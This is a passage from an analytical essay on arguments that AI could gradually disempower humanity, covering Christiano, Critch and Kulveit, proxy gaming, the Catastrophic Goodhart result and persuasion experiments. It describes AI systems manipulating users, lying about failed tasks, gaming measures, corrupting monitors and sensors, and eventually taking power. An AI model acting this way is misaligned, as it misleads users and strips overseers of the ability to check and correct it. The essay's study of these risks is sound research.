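# Communication and culture in arguments for gradual human disempowerment

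## The three arguments and the question put to them

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, without anyone seizing power at a single moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its present name, though others had made similar arguments earlier. Each of the three arguments below has a role for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, select or translate what people read and say, or that answer them. Whether its conclusion depends on that role is a separate question.

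The older picture of AI catastrophe is a takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, escapes its makers' control and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Gradual disempowerment, unlike a takeover, may have no clear date or culprit. Companies, ministries and households hand one task after another to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply, and at some point people can no longer change society's overall direction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI systems conspiring to cause it.

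The word "irreversible" matters because people often lose influence and regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, uses separate quantities for the level of influence and its permanence. $H_{\text{agency}}$ runs from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence. A low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ means a high estimated probability that people lose their agency for good. The citizens of an occupied country may have an $H_{\text{agency}}$ near 0 and still govern themselves again a decade later. Permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. A single number also doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a society in which a few hundred owners decide everything might score as high as one in which everybody decides a little.

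Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than they do now, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and his co-authors compare people in the absolute case to "cattle in an industrial farm", a comparison that Jedlička (2026) highlights in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because incomes and health can keep improving while it happens. It is also easier to dismiss, at least until one asks what would keep people comfortable when they depend on systems they cannot direct.

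Some researchers also use "disempowerment" for something that happens to one person at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, deals with "situational disempowerment", as when manipulation leads someone to act on values that are not really their own. Even a great many such cases would not by themselves amount to gradual disempowerment, since the economy and the state might still respond to people, misled or not. The study does propose a link between the two. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are faster and more skilled, but their output expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, then important work starts to drift even though a human approves it.

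### Three arguments

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. He thought a sudden takeover was probably the wrong picture and offered two stories instead, one about goals that are easy to measure and one about AI systems that seek influence. Both involve manipulation. In the first story, people really do grow richer for a while, but they lose control over where society is going.

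In 2021 Andrew Critch described the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A production web is a group of fully automated companies that supply one another and need no human workers or customers. Critch told the story in several versions, changing which jobs go first and which institutions adapt, to argue that no single company or AI system causes the outcome. All of these versions end in human extinction, which goes well beyond absolute disempowerment. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with a less certain ending, in which people might still shut the web down, though with great losses. News and public relations appear in some tellings and hardly at all in others.

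Kulveit and five co-authors released their paper in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They examine the economy, culture and the state as whole social systems. They treat culture separately and ask what happens to it when machines take over much of the work of creating and choosing ideas.

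Jedlička pairs the 2025 paper with another gradual scenario, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI pile up until society collapses. A disempowered society, by contrast, might run smoothly.

### Whimper and bang

Readers easily run Christiano's two stories together. "Going out with a whimper" is his phrase for Part I, which is about proxies: measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, such as reported satisfaction for a good life. "Going out with a bang" is his phrase for Part II, which is about influence-seeking systems, meaning AI systems that work to gain and keep influence, whatever task people gave them. In Part II Christiano expects the systems to behave well for as long as good behaviour pays. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. A slow conspiracy of scheming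 machines is therefore not what he meant by the whimper. ("Whimper" had an earlier career too: Kulveit and colleagues point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had used it for a class of slow existential risks.)

The mistake is understandable, because the essay doesn't clearly separate the two problems. Christiano wrote that they would interact, and that influence-seeking systems would spend their early years making themselves useful in the world of Part I. Safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, treated the parts as separate threat models in their *Threat Model Literature Review* of November 2022. They found Part I ambiguous about whether its AI systems seek power, and noted that Christiano's later comments suggest he imagined that they do. They still analysed it without power-seeking, partly because many people already read it that way, and grouped it with the production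 web, among stories where harm comes from many interacting systems.

If nothing is working against people, as that reading holds, it is less believable that they would fail to fix the problem. The reviewers list this among the reading's weaknesses. Something else would have to explain people's failure, and an obvious candidate is a breakdown in their ability to find things out and communicate with one another.

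Part II also has a quiet ending. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, leaders may one day issue an order and find that nothing happens. Christiano adds that influence-seekers could bring about similar "bloodless revolutions" legally, or by manipulation and deception. The bang itself falls outside the definition of gradual disempowerment, but this version comes close, because power may have shifted over years before anyone tests who holds it.

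### Channels and culture

A communication channel is any means by which people inform one another, persuade one another or coordinate, such as news, search, messaging, advice and public debate. Culture is what people acquire from others through such channels, including beliefs, practices, values, art and media.

Someone can control a channel of communication, as when a government closes a newspaper or a company changes what its search engine puts first. Critch describes a faster variant of the production web in which automated organisations run anonymous news sites, so that the public reads what suits those organisations without knowing who publishes it.

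Culture can change with nobody in control, as it did when men stopped wearing hats without any government deciding they should. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account of government around 2049, describes a darker case. People go on making things, but the values that support human welfare fade from view "not through suppression but because they fail optimization". There is no censor to remove, because the values fade when the systems that pick what people see reward something else.

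The remedies therefore differ. A court can fine the owner of a captured channel, or a competitor can displace them, but nobody owns a drifting culture. Honest channels will not necessarily reverse the drift, since an accurate translator conveys cruel ideas as faithfully as kind ones. The two problems also affect each other. Anyone who controls many channels for long enough will change the culture, though perhaps not as they intended.

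### Five parts that communication can play

"Communication matters" could mean at least five different things in an argument for gradual disempowerment, and a single argument may use more than one of them.

- Communication may cause the loss itself. People stop steering because something has changed what they believe or want, or has beaten them at persuasion. The end of Christiano's Part I comes near to this, with human reasoning unable to compete with systematic manipulation.
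- It may prevent correction. Here the loss has another cause, such as automation, and people could still reverse it if they agreed on what was wrong and acted together. In Critch's faster variant, favourable news coverage is one of the reasons why they do not.
- It may hide the loss. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded.
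- It may carry power from one social system to another. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that gain from replacing workers and spend part of the gain on shaping public opinion and policy, which makes further replacement easier. The power comes from the economy, and communication moves it into politics and culture.
- It may be merely a symptom. In *Policy myopia*, elections still take place and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Public debate in such a country would be hollow because the decisions had moved elsewhere, and livelier debate would not by itself bring them back.

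Hiding a loss and preventing its correction often go together, but one can happen without the other. People may see exactly what is happening and have no means of organising against it. They may also fail to notice a loss they could not have reversed anyway.

Preventing correction deserves the closest look because Jedlička's critique focuses on it. He objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it, so society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters made AI an issue in their 2023 dispute with the studios. Jedlička grants that the machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, but argues that people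 do resist and that their resistance can change how a technology develops.

The objection is weaker against Christiano, who expects populist pushes for reform, and even some states to slow AI down, and gives reasons why both would fail. But if resistance is the normal response, anyone who predicts gradual disempowerment should explain why resistance would fail. Corrupted communication is one possible explanation. Others are force, economic dependence and competition between states, all of which would work even on a perfectly informed public. Jedlička's own theory of resistance also gives communication considerable weight. He holds that people act on their interpretation of events, and that movements need a shared account of what is wrong before they can organise. An AI system that shaped this account could weaken a movement before it formed.

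### The removal test

One way to test how much a claim contributes to an argument is to remove it and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Suppose somebody predicts that a rented house will be a ruin in ten years. The roof leaks, a brown stain is spreading across the bedroom ceiling, and the tenant keeps telling the landlord, who lives abroad, that all is well. The prediction would hold without the stain, which is only a symptom of the leak. The reassurances don't let in the rain, but the prediction depends on them, because a landlord who knew about the leak would send a roofer. If the landlord is bankrupt, the reassurances no longer matter, because he couldn't pay for the repair even if he knew.

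So the result depends on what the rest of the argument assumes about people's ability to act once they know. The test can also mislead when there are two sufficient causes. If the house's foundations are sinking too, the house will be ruined even if either the leak or the sinking is removed, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither does any harm. The test also shows only whether a conclusion follows, so an argument that doesn't need its claim about communication may still be wrong about the economy.

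Applied to gradual disempowerment, the test keeps the AI systems' capabilities and the pressure to use them unchanged, but removes one of two claims from the argument. In the first version, communication channels stay accurate and open, so people can learn what is happening and talk about it freely. In the second, culture remains as responsive to people as it is today. An argument may still hold in one version but fail in the other.

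Better communication might also limit the loss without preventing it, just as a house might end up damp instead of ruined if the tenant is honest but the landlord is slow. It might make an absolute loss relative, or a permanent loss reversible. Making the loss reversible would defeat the argument outright, because a loss that people can undo is not gradual disempowerment.

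## How optimising for measurable results turns into manipulation

Part I of Christiano's essay begins with the example of a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whatever works, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find a message that will win him over. The results are quick and easy to measure. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. No trial before polling day can settle that, and even years later someone would have to guess what her opponent would have done. The helper has to understand why advice is good, because no score can distinguish good advice from bad.

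*What failure looks like* gives more pairs like this. Police can reduce reported crime or prevent crime. A financial adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper or the client's real control over resources. People and institutions already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the gap, because it works by searching through huge numbers of possible actions for those that score well.

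Tobias Baumann, commenting on the essay, doubted that AI would make the problem worse. He argued that organisations have always pursued what they could measure, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that AI need not always be best at easily measured goals, and said that by machine learning he meant a few particular techniques, which try many things and do more of what works. The first step of the argument is therefore a forecast about how people will build AI, and better methods could make it false.

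### Why weaker reasoning is already a loss

Christiano says that "humans thinking and talking about the future they want to create" now have the power to steer society. The rest of Part I depends on this claim. Profits, crime figures and approval ratings also influence where society goes, but they don't describe the future people want. People work that out by arguing about it, which is also how they discover that a figure no longer measures what they thought it did.

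If people have influence through reasoning and discussion, they lose it as soon as these become weak compared with the other forces, even if nothing else has gone wrong yet. This can happen without people reasoning any worse, because the other forces can grow stronger. In Part I, those forces are AI systems that have learnt by trial and error to get results, including results that depend on what people believe.

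### How the proxies fail

Christiano gives four examples of the proxies people use to try to harness these systems. Companies pursue profit, which is a fair proxy for value to customers as long as the easiest way to make money is to sell people what they want. A more powerful search for profit also finds ways to manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Investors pursue returns and end up with the deceitful advisers mentioned earlier. Police forces aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and end up hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators aim to look as if they are solving problems, which becomes easiest when voters can no longer see the problems.

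Some of these abuses, such as theft and extortion, have little to do with communication. But complaints, a sense of security and a good opinion of a law are things people report about themselves or their surroundings. When a proxy consists of what people say, it can be improved by changing what they believe, which is often easier than changing the world.

At first, people notice when a system games its measure, and they fix it. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a system that cuts recorded crime by making the report form longer, and a traffic system that sends cars round in circles because moving cars don't count as a jam. He found such cases reassuring because a system's failures would embarrass its owners many times before it produced a trick that nobody noticed. He expected the result to be not much worse than modern capitalism.

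Christiano accepts the early part of that story, in which people recognise a failing proxy, improve it, and ban the worst abuses. He disagrees about what happens as society becomes more complicated. In his account, spotting the next trick becomes too hard for unaided people, so they give the job to systems that also learn by trial and error. These systems need a target, perhaps the number of faults that an inspector later confirms, so the repair work comes to rely on a proxy too. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that even the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it is likely to be automated. Hobson's examples also illustrate a selection effect, though he drew the opposite conclusion from them. Each round of repairs removes the tricks that people can see and leaves the others.

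This process gives no clear warning at any point, partly because the systems also optimise for the appearance of prosperity. Their behaviour resembles familiar vices such as corporate lobbying, so educated people can disagree in good faith about whether the purposes of AI systems are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Much of the public senses that something is wrong, but its demands for reform are misdirected.

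### What selection does to a flawed score

Whether pursuing a proxy hard really ruins the goal behind it is partly a mathematical question. The following example is only an illustration, with invented quantities. Give each message to Bob a persuasion score

$$S = H + M,$$

where $H$ is how far the message helps him judge well and $M$ is how far it manipulates him. Let the two be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A campaign drafts some messages and sends the one with the highest score.

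Since $H$ and $M$ vary equally, helpfulness makes up half of the winning score on average. The best of 10 messages has an expected score of about 2.18, so its expected helpfulness is about 1.09. With 1,000 messages, these rise to about 4.58 and 2.29. Manipulation rises by the same amount as helpfulness, which Bob may well resent, but selection alone does not harm him here because the message he receives is far more helpful than one picked at random.

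In the last column of the table, manipulation ($M$) has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than under the bell curve. $M$ follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Messages tried | Expected helpfulness if manipulation is normal | Expected helpfulness if manipulation is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | about 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0.35 |
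| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | about 0.03 |

A little selection still helps Bob, but a great deal of it brings him almost back to where he would be with a random message. Among a million drafts the winner nearly always owes its place to some freakishly manipulative feature, which carries no information about whether the draft is helpful. (This heavy-tailed distribution also has a larger variance than the standard normal, but that isn't what does the damage. With a normal distribution of the same variance, the best of 1,000 would still have an expected helpfulness of about 1.62, and the figure would keep rising.)

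Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy as $X + V$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. If $X$ and $V$ are independent, $X$ has a heavy tail of a well-behaved kind, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then

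$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

This means that demanding an ever higher score eventually gains nothing in true value. More hopefully, they also proved that if the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential curve and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection can increase true value without limit.

Their main concern was a safeguard that developers use when they train language models on human ratings. Developers penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new behaviour have the same probabilities. A similar penalty for departing from ordinary messages can fail to restrain a persuasive system when the errors in its score are heavy-tailed. Suppose the system behaves almost as before, but produces an output with a score above $t$ with probability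 $c/t$. Its average score rises by roughly $c$ or more however large $t$ is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A campaign that almost always sent ordinary messages, but very occasionally sent a devastating one, would pass the check.

There is little evidence that real errors have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models, which are programs trained to score text as human raters would. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written sequences and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about messages that a much stronger system has designed to influence people.

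Christiano's argument requires a trade-off between manipulation and help as well as a heavy tail. Without that trade-off, Bob ends up no worse off than with a random message. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a plainer version of the same work, a reader objected that the "catastrophe" merely leaves people as well off as if nobody had optimised at all. A co-author agreed that true value cannot fall below that level while error and value are independent. The trade-off may often exist, since a thirty-second advertisement has no room for both manipulation and help, and the most persuasive claim about Alice's opponent may be a false one that crowds out the truth. Another reader argued more generally that superhumanly clever manipulation would not behave like random noise added to an honest judgement.

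Dependence of this sort can make hard selection fail even when the errors have light tails and average out to zero. For example, if the score is exactly right for very good and very bad messages and noisy only for mediocre ones, hard selection picks mediocre messages whose scores happen to be too high. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in experiments that optimising too hard for the scores of small reward models made the output worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains this result.

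Christiano must therefore assume that AI systems search very widely, that the most effective manipulation either scores far higher than honest help could or displaces it, and that people cannot correct the score quickly enough. The mathematics does not require manipulation of real people to work this way, but experiments on persuasion and user approval provide evidence on whether it does.

### Looking good on every instrument

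Two years later, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) addressed the assumption about correction. ("Outer" means that the failure is in the goal people train a system to pursue, rather than in a different goal the system picks up by accident.) Society tries much harder in this story, which is mostly about how it monitors AI systems.

Machine learning first takes over factories, shipping, investment and the design of weapons. People soon stop understanding the designs, so they can no longer train systems to produce plans that look sensible to an expert. Instead, they judge systems by results, such as whether dividends arrive and whether cities survive war games. Some systems then cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take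 a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything seems fine.

None of these problems is hard to fix. People penalise an adviser if a fraud later comes to light, use the corrected figures when an audit turns out to be wrong, and check the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install a hundred cameras where there was one. The systems learn to make sure that nothing will look suspicious the following year either. For a long time the easiest way to do that is to behave well, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

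People can improve the monitoring only by thinking of new ways things might go wrong, which they do slowly. Eventually machines build the cameras and the communications networks, and the only way to learn whether a factory makes household goods or weapons is to ask another AI system. Watchdog systems still produce warnings, which lead to real changes early on. But a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and people lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. When they investigate, an ordinary auditor reports no problem, while one trained to be sceptical reports a problem that it cannot demonstrate in terms they would understand.

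At the end of the story, the machines take over the sensors, fill the records with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This ending falls outside gradual disempowerment because it is a seizure of power. But by then people have long been unable to check what is going on, and the experts in the story are not surprised.

This failure differs from the one that threatens Bob. The people in the 2021 story can talk to one another freely, and Christiano supposed that their AI systems would still protect them from most manipulative messages. But all their information about the automated economy depends on systems rewarded for making things look good. Even an excellent public debate about the economy would rely on reports that none of them could check.

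Christiano's story differs from his central forecast. In it, the technical problem is harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In a December interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that people succeed. He thought the loss would be close to total if they failed as badly as possible.

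### Whether agency losses stay small

The economist Robin Hanson thought that Part I contradicted a large body of existing research. Economists call someone who hires help a principal and the helper an agent. An agent who knows or does things the principal cannot see may earn something extra, called an "agency rent", and the principal may get less than they wanted. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson argued that such losses normally grow in proportion to the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people may lose twice as much to them and still be better off.

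Hanson thinks cleverer agents make no difference to this. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as agents can be, and the losses in these models are still modest. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose ministers to run the kingdom. He doubts that the child would do worse with able ministers than with dull ones, let alone that the ablest would bring complete ruin. He says anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why.

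One answer is that the models assume a working legal system. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), replied that agents betray their principals as fully as possible when they can get away with it, so Hanson's conclusion holds only while institutions or rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position. A monarch benefits less from able ministers if they appoint the judges who are supposed to restrain them.

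Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the research and consulted several economists. They found very few models in which the principal is less capable than the agent, and only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which excludes harmful actions the principal did not anticipate. Results vary so much with small changes in the assumptions that Carlier and Davidson would not draw conclusions about AI from them in either direction.

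They also asked Christiano whether he expected enormous agency rents. He said he did not, but that ordinary rents would be enough, because they would make AI systems collectively rich, and people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict.

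This reply meets Hanson's objection but somewhat weakens Part I. The reply describes relative disempowerment, whereas Part I's economy of theft and police intimidation sounds much worse. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the essay was reasonable. They also report an observation by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimised them harder, and life has got better. Christiano can answer that people were able to understand and repair those earlier proxies. If so, his argument depends entirely on people losing that ability, and history has no example of this happening on such a scale.

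It is also unclear how large the rents would be. Carlier and Davidson note that rents tend to be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor. Competition lowers them, and there may be plenty of it because AI systems are easy to copy. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) applies the framework to agents built on language models. Owners cannot fully observe these agents, partly because the agents' reasoning depends on parameters that nobody can read. Some experiments also suggest that such agents may disclose information selectively when their objectives conflict with those of their overseers. This evidence supports the premise about monitoring but does not measure the losses.

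Carlier and Davidson expected that if people could not enforce their agreements with AI systems, they would promptly realise it and stop using those systems. But clients may not realise it if an AI adviser controls what they hear. Even clients who do realise it may keep the adviser because it still earns them more than it takes.

### The missing armies

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that its wording left out military force. He argued that once armies consist of machines, AI systems with badly chosen goals would end up with military power that people could not resist even if they were united. Shulman thought readers were coming away believing that the scenario involved no such army. He cited a Vox article that described Christiano's first scenario as one in which humans become irrelevant under the machines.

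Christiano replied that robot armies mattered to Part II but were not an early concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by rewarding actions that produce videos human judges find acceptable. Those videos would still look fine as society went badly wrong, and the problems would lie in facts too complicated for the judges to understand. He emphasised this stage because he believed it was the last at which anyone could prevent the outcome.

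He conceded that Part I is "misleading" about time. If a civilisation is capturing all of its sun's output by 2050, he wrote, hardly anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps after about a year, so the slow loss would only briefly precede a fast one. In his 2021 story, he estimated more loosely that 3 to 30 years might pass between the world becoming noticeably strange and technology racing out of reach.

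Shulman also doubted that the middle of the story could last. He thought people with reasonably trustworthy AI would immediately use it to make better AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks, while people who could no longer undo such harms would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought the most likely failures were near misses, in which people prevented the crudest disasters but missed the subtle one. If Shulman is right, Part I describes a brief transition to one of two extremes, the worse of which would be settled by force.

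### Part I without its claim about communication

Without manipulation, the companies, police forces and ministries in Part I would report truthfully, and people could freely discuss what they learn. Companies could still profit from theft and from capturing their regulators, and police could still intimidate people. But people would recognise these abuses, and by Christiano's own account they repair a proxy once they see it failing. A lasting loss would therefore require some other obstacle to repair. Christiano mentions the fear that a country which slows down will fall behind its rivals. In the 2021 story, people also cannot use an honest report about an automated factory because they cannot understand it. The argument survives with these obstacles, but it then depends on competition and the limits of human understanding.

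The argument in Part I can hold without anyone lying, but it fails if people can also understand what they hear. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, half expected the problem to solve itself for this reason, since people could use increasingly capable AI to strengthen their own reasoning. Christiano can reply that a system that truly improves people's reasoning does for everybody what the honest helper was supposed to do for Bob, and that Part I starts from the claim that trial and error is bad at producing such help. Assuming that people have it already therefore denies the argument's premise.

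Keeping culture as responsive to people as it is today makes far less difference. The people in Part I want much the same things as people do now, and they lose because their wishes have less and less influence.

One commenter quotes a later remark in which Christiano treats the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI, and calls such power-seeking the main way the problem becomes locked in. If that is right, bad information can explain how people lose their influence but not why they never regain it. Without systems that hold on to power, Part I might describe a bad few decades followed by a recovery.

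## What experiments show about persuasion and human judgement

Experiments can test two of the claims behind the first part of Christiano's essay. One is that a system rewarded for a measurable response, such as a vote or a thumbs-up, will learn to manipulate the people who respond. The other is that people's own reasoning cannot keep up with such systems. Most of the evidence comes from short text conversations, some of them with simulated people. It is stronger evidence that these effects can occur than of how much they could change a society.

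### Training on a thumbs-up

The most direct way to test the claim about manipulation is to train a model to win users' approval and see whether it manipulates them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers adjusted the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, continuing until the ratings stopped improving.

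Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, so the model began to claim that the booking had gone through or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In a therapy setting, users gave high ratings when the model endorsed something harmful they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs, so it learnt to encourage them. In two other settings, it left out the drawbacks of dangerous choices and agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

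The researchers tested whether a few gullible users could affect training by letting only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users reward bad advice. The trained model identified these users from cues in their background and gave them harmful advice, while treating nearly everyone else properly. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Attempts to fix the model went much as Christiano would predict. Adding safety examples improved its scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove bad conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it steered users away from booking at all instead, which is harder to detect. When the trained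 model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

These results depend on how the simulated users rated responses, which the researchers designed. They concede that the setting about dangerous choices is unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training will find and exploit even a rare weakness in the ratings, but it doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are among real people. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, that used human raters. In that study, training on ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

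Ratings from real users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, fill part of the gap. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It used Claude to find conversations that could disempower the user, for example by confirming a dubious belief, judging other people on the user's behalf or scripting a personal decision. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had plainly come to believe something false, but well below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted against their own values.

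So approval was a warning sign only when people noticed the harm. Christiano expects any proxy that consists of what people report to have this weakness. The data are observational, though. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Developers often train their assistants on the scores of a reward model, also called a preference model. The same researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them using the preference model's scores. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the selection became stricter. This counts against the simple version of the claim, that any training on human approval pushes assistants towards manipulation.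 But it is not very reassuring, because the preference model did not remove the behaviour either.

### Competing for an audience

In Part I, companies and politicians compete for people's money and votes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulates that competition on a small scale. Two small language models, instructed to stay truthful, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They then used another model to check new messages for deception and other harms.

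El and Zou's detailed results are much weaker than the paired figures in their abstract, which reports, for example, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" means how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's. The two figures come from different training methods, and the pair for elections comes from two different models. The 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the deception check three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had identical rates.

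Some of the other effects were much larger. Under the same training, disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent in one model's social media posts but fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent in the other's. When the researchers replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, populist campaign language and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

In one check with real people, participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), so the gain in appeal carried over to them. It is less clear whether the dishonesty would carry over too, because real users can draw on what they know and punish invented claims. Competition for an audience can make a small model less honest, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the audience.

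### What changes people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

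Tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect in these experiments. The researchers gave models a participant's views, sometimes with personal details, or trained them on such information. This added about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Instructing models to supply a lot of information and evidence made a bigger difference. It was the best of eight strategies and moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Reframing the issue in terms of the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

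Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. About four in five claims were accurate overall. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when instructed to use information and 78 per cent of the time when given a different instruction. The researchers also did roughly what Alice's campaign would do. They trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points of persuasion.

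Optimising for a measured change of mind therefore made the models somewhat less accurate. But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims helped after controlling for the total number of claims. The models seem to persuade by making many claims, and the conditions that produce many claims also produce more errors. In the most persuasive combinations the researchers could identify, an average conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent (roughly seven) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was fewer than 6 claims, of which 16 per cent (roughly one) were inaccurate.

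These results do not show the exceptionally effective manipulation that causes the harm in the earlier selection example. Searching through 12 or 20 replies would probably not find such manipulation even if it exists.

### Experts against machines

The claim that human reasoning cannot keep up with AI would look weak if skilled, well-prepared people could match AI at persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited such people and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the experiments used ten British policy questions that the debaters in the study had helped to choose. The table shows the average change in opinion compared with people who chatted to an AI about something non-political.

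| Who did the persuading | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
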